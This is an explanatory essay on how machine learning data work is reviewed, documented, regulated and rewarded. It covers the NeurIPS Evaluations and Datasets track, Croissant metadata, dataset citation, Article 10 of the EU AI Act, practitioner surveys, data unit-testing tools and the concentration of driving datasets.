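Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone, without inspecting it. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered, and conscientious reviewers may be more likely to answer surveys, in which case the true share who didn't inspect the data was higher. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell whether the new rules led more reviewers to look at the data. The automated summaries that came with the rules may have helped, since 69% of the reviewers found them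 useful, but they may also have given busy reviewers another reason not to open the files.

Croissant also has an optional extension for "responsible AI" information, such as how people collected the data, what biases it may have and whether it contains sensitive material. Few authors used it in 2025. For 2026 the organisers made a minimal set of these fields compulsory and provided an online editor for them, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues). Reviewers see a warning if the fields are missing.

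This rule will almost certainly increase the number of completed fields, but it may not lead to more careful work. Arda and colleagues offer a tool that drafts the metadata from the dataset's paper, and the best system they tested was a language model that processed the whole paper in one pass. This saves authors a dull job, but a faithful draft can contain only information already in the paper, so it won't identify who is missing from the data if the authors never considered that.

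### From "Datasets and Benchmarks" to "Evaluations and Datasets"

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. The organisers argued that as models become more alike and widely available, researchers' conclusions depend more on how they evaluate the models. Researchers who submit a dataset now have to explain what claims it should support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. Those who release data for training better models should also explain how others could tell that the models are better. The organisers say it is not enough to release a large collection without specifying its purpose.

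One reading is that this recognises data work as science. The track now explicitly welcomes audits of existing datasets, studies of why benchmarks fail, and negative results. A paper doesn't have to introduce a model or beat an earlier score. Datasets for training remain eligible. The new demand is also sensible if data quality means fitness for a use, because authors can't show that a dataset is fit for a use they haven't named.

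The other reading is that the track has narrowed. The NeurIPS call for papers says that datasets should not be "endpoints in themselves", so a dataset qualifies by helping people judge models. This standard is harder to meet for broad collections whose best uses nobody can foresee, such as recordings of a dying language. Reviewing also became double-blind by default, although in 2022 the organisers had justified a separate track partly because it is hard to hide who made a dataset. Authors who can't make their data anonymous have to ask for an exception.

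Both readings are partly right, but the change is smaller than the new name suggests, since most accepted papers already presented their data as part of an evaluation. ImageNet would probably have qualified, because Fei-Fei Li had a clear idea of what it would let researchers test. Researchers whose main contribution is a collection rather than a test are the most likely to lose out. Anyone submitting a dataset larger than 4 gigabytes must now also supply a small sample, which should help reviewers and makes it harder for them to justify judging the data without seeing it.

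### Data journals and data citation

Data papers also have their own journal, the Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research, which is peer-reviewed and, unlike a conference track, has no annual deadline. Longjohn and colleagues mention it alongside the NeurIPS track as an attempt to correct the undervaluing of data work. There seems to be no study of whether publishing in it has helped anyone's career.

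Longjohn and colleagues want researchers to cite the dataset as well as the paper about it. To make this possible, each dataset needs a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. Websites could then count citations, downloads and experiments, and dataset creators could show those numbers to employers and funders. Hugging Face and Kaggle already issue DOIs, but Rondina and colleagues found one on only 9% of the pages they examined.

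Citing a particular version of a dataset would also help science directly. Longjohn and colleagues give the example of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that students and researchers have used for decades. Several versions circulated with different measurements for a few flowers, so accuracy figures in many papers aren't strictly comparable. A version number in each citation would have exposed the problem.

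Citation counts are a flawed way to reward data work, though. Most citations of the data papers that Kotti and colleagues studied did not involve using the data. Download counts are also flawed, because popular datasets appear at the top of the list and so attract still more downloads. Neither measure would do much to reward someone who spends a month correcting labels in another group's dataset, unless the corrected version gets its own identifier.

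### What European law requires

Laws can require careful data work whatever its standing. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and essential services. The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases and reduce them. Other articles require them to document the data and keep logs. Research on systems that are not yet on the market is exempt.

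Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, illustrate this with a program that screens job applications. The team would first record the program's purpose and its legal basis for using people's data. While preparing the data, the team would ask whether missing applications make the dataset unrepresentative. Before release, it would check how well the program performs for different groups, and afterwards it would monitor whether the data still fit the purpose.

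The Act doesn't specify how many errors are too many, so engineers who want a number have to wait for technical standards. The Act can also conflict with privacy law, under which companies may collect no more personal data than they need. The company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the program is unfair to an ethnic group. An amendment in 2026 gave developers more freedom to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

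The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So there are no results from Article 10 yet. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards showing how to comply. Two studies published in February 2026 show whether the people who will have to follow Article 10 are ready.

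### How practitioners are preparing

Starting in November 2024, Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who worked on machine learning products. Missing values were the most common data problem (43%), followed by missing documentation (41%). The most common reason people gave for dealing with data problems was the effect on the model's performance (68%), which would have motivated them even without any law.

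Practitioners who worked with their company's legal team were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, and the others with 1.9. The researchers conclude that organisations should set up regular contact between practitioners and legal teams. That is probably good advice, but banks and hospitals tend to have both lawyers and compulsory training, so the training may explain part of the difference. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and asked people to pass the survey on, and large companies were overrepresented.

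Such surveys could easily mislead. Teams that took steps to represent different groups fairly were also more likely to report biased data as a problem (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). Wang and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that the steps failed. Teams are more likely to take such steps where bias is already visible, and people who look for bias find more of it.

In the second study, Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, and much of what the practitioners described was paperwork. Someone in finance spent weeks each year turning the team's technical workflow into a 200-page compliance report. Other teams had datasheets, but usually wrote them after finishing the work and let them go out of date. One participant said that after lawyers had approved the initial design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. At another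 company, the engineers and lawyers each thought the other group was reviewing certain procedures.

But the law had also changed some decisions. One practitioner was "extra careful" because a large privacy fine could bankrupt the company. When the interviewers described a promising dataset of unclear origin, several participants said they would refuse to use it until someone established where it came from. Others admitted that they sometimes put deadlines first, and one might try the data "just to see if it helps". Most of this caution came from the EU's general privacy law, enforceable since 2018, which participants knew much better than the AI Act. Fines and audits seem to make companies pay attention to data, at least the parts an auditor is likely to check.

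### Testing data before training

Engineers can also automate some of the checking. A data unit test is a short program that checks whether a new batch of data satisfies a rule. In the eye-screening project, the rules might require that every grade be a whole number from 0 to 4, that no patient number be blank, and that no patient appear in both the training and test sets. If a batch breaks a rule, the software sets it aside and alerts an engineer. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes three widely used systems of this kind: Great Expectations, Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ.

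Such a test could have prevented one of the failures Sculley and colleagues describe, in which a model kept relying on old product numbers after somebody deleted the code that supplied them. A rule that the column of old numbers must never be empty would have flagged the next batch of data.

Writing rules for a table with hundreds of columns is tedious, so some systems suggest rules based on a sample of the data. The suggestions can be too strict or too loose. If the oldest patient in the sample is 89, a strict rule rejects the first 90-year-old. Engineers stop reading the alerts after enough false alarms. A loose rule might accept an age of 400.

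Chen and colleagues tested automatic suggestions on five datasets. They deliberately damaged batches of data and checked whether each system could identify the batches that would make a later program crash or give wrong output.

| System | Harmful batches it caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 14.4% | 65.8% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 42.7% | 65.1% |
| PrismaDV, using GPT-5 | 86.6% | 70.5% |

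PrismaDV, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to read the code that will process the data and infer its assumptions. For example, code that divides by a patient's weight assumes that the weight is not zero. The gain is large, but the researchers also designed the benchmark and added the errors artificially. In practice, engineers edit the rules that Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation suggest, so both tools probably do better with skilled users than they did here.

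Data unit tests change daily practice more directly than datasheets do, because a failed test can stop a batch from proceeding. Automated validation was the most wanted feature in Wang and colleagues' survey, and 22% of respondents were already using scripts or tools built in-house. But the tests can miss wrong labels: if a grader marks a moderate case as mild, the label is still a valid number in the right column and passes every rule above. And because successful tests prevent problems, they may make good data work even harder for managers to notice.

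### Have hiring and promotion changed?

Nobody has measured whether data work counts for more in hiring and promotion than it did in 2021. Publishing dataset papers in the main NeurIPS proceedings has probably helped the researchers who wrote them, since academic employers pay attention to papers at leading conferences. Companies show less sign of change. The practitioners Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that performance evaluations and project schedules rarely recognised the time they spent on data quality. The reforms also don't raise what annotators are paid, although datasheets include a question about pay.

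Research on self-driving cars shows why more publications may not be enough. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new datasets of real driving, which together cover nearly 50 countries. Yet a few datasets get most of the citations. The three most widely used, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, cover only a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The makers of the neglected datasets got a publication, but they didn't get many users, or the money and staff to keep the data available after students graduated and grants ran out.

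The neglected datasets may be very useful. Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model on recordings from India and from northern Europe in bad weather, and it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to watch. These selected examples show that the popular benchmarks can miss serious weaknesses, though not how often the model fails.

Yoo and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could search all the datasets by place, weather or type of sensor. One group could upload recordings and another could label them, and users could report errors and submit corrections. This would solve practical problems such as broken links and incompatible file formats. It would not by itself give researchers a reason to use the Indian recordings, because reviewers recognise KITTI and can compare new scores on it with earlier ones.

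It also would not reward the people who keep the platform running. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers get credit almost entirely through publications, so annotation, software tools and maintenance go largely unrecognised. They suggest recognising contributors through download counts, records of use and ratings, and point to iNaturalist, a website where volunteers have contributed millions of observations of plants and animals. But most of those volunteers enjoy the activity and don't need credit for it to get a job, whereas a doctoral student deciding whether to spend six months relabelling street scenes does. Download counts will help that student only if hiring committees take them seriously.
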